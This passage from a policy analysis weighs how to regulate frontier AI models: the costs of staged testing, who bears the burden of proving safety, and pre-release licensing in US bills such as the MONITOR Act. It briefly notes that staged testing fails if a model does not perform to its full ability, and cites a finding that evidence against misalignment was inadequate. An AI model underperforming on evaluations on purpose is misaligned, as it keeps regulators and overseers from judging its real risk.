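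The savings from testing in stages depend on how many models fail the initial test and skip the full evaluation. Suppose the initial test uses 1 unit of resources and the full evaluation uses 100 (invented figures). If 30 of 50 models fail the initial test, testing in stages uses 2,050 units instead of 5,000. But if a regulator tests five frontier models and all pass the initial test, testing in stages uses 505 units instead of 500. The savings therefore come almost entirely from weaker models. The initial test also works only if the model performs to its full ability.

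Mougan and colleagues would also weigh the burden against the provider's size and capacity, and consider whether the provider created its own constraints. A company that schedules only a week for testing should not be able to complain that a month is too long. Making allowances for small companies is harder to justify when the danger is severe, because their models can help an attacker as much as a large company's can.

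### The case for putting the burden on every frontier model

The opposing view is that the developer of any frontier model should have to show that it is safe, and that a regulator should not have to justify each test first. Developers know their models best and profit from releasing them, while other people bear much of the harm if developers misjudge their safety. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers still partly decide for themselves what "frontier" and "safe" mean and when to stop testing. A regulator may lack the information needed to prove that a test is worthwhile.

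Some American campaigners want to take these decisions away from the companies. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate (ARI, 2026), groups including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They rejected the idea that companies should choose how closely others examine them, but did not ask for developers to prove safety before every release.

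For the most capable models, the two views would lead to much the same tests. Mougan and colleagues accept that the precautionary principle in EU law gives considerable weight to testing until the evaluators are confident, and cheap tests will rarely show that such a model is safe. The views differ most when even the best tests leave doubt. The developer then has to wait if it carries the burden of proof, but can release the model if the regulator carries it.

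A strict burden of proof might block nearly every model. Anthropic's July models would not have met it, because METR found the evidence against misalignment inadequate even though it thought the risk low. A competitor's model would also fail without better evidence. Whether that would be too cautious again depends on how the harm a dangerous model could do compares with the loss from holding back safe ones. A workable rule would also have to state how much confidence it requires.

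### Approval before release in the US bills

The Act lets a provider release a general-purpose model without prior approval. The provider assesses the risks, and the Commission can step in later. In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead create a licensing system in which developers of advanced models would need approval before each release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach.

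MONITOR is one of three major frontier AI bills before Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) also argues for requiring independent monitors at all companies, so that coverage doesn't depend on which ones volunteer.

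Approval before release protects people from harm that a later recall cannot undo, such as an attacker copying an openly released model. It also delays every safe model in the class. If 50 models each wait a month and reviewers stop one dangerous release, the policy is worthwhile only if that release would have done more damage than the 50 delays combined.

MONITOR would be uniform only among "advanced" models, so someone has to define "advanced". If lawmakers use training computation, they will miss efficient models, as the EU threshold does. If they use capability, someone has to test each model to find out whether it needs a licence. A licence is also a heavier burden than the EU's duties, which gives developers more reason to build models that fall just outside the definition. If the definition leaves out 20% of dangerous models, even perfect reviewers can stop only the remaining 80%.
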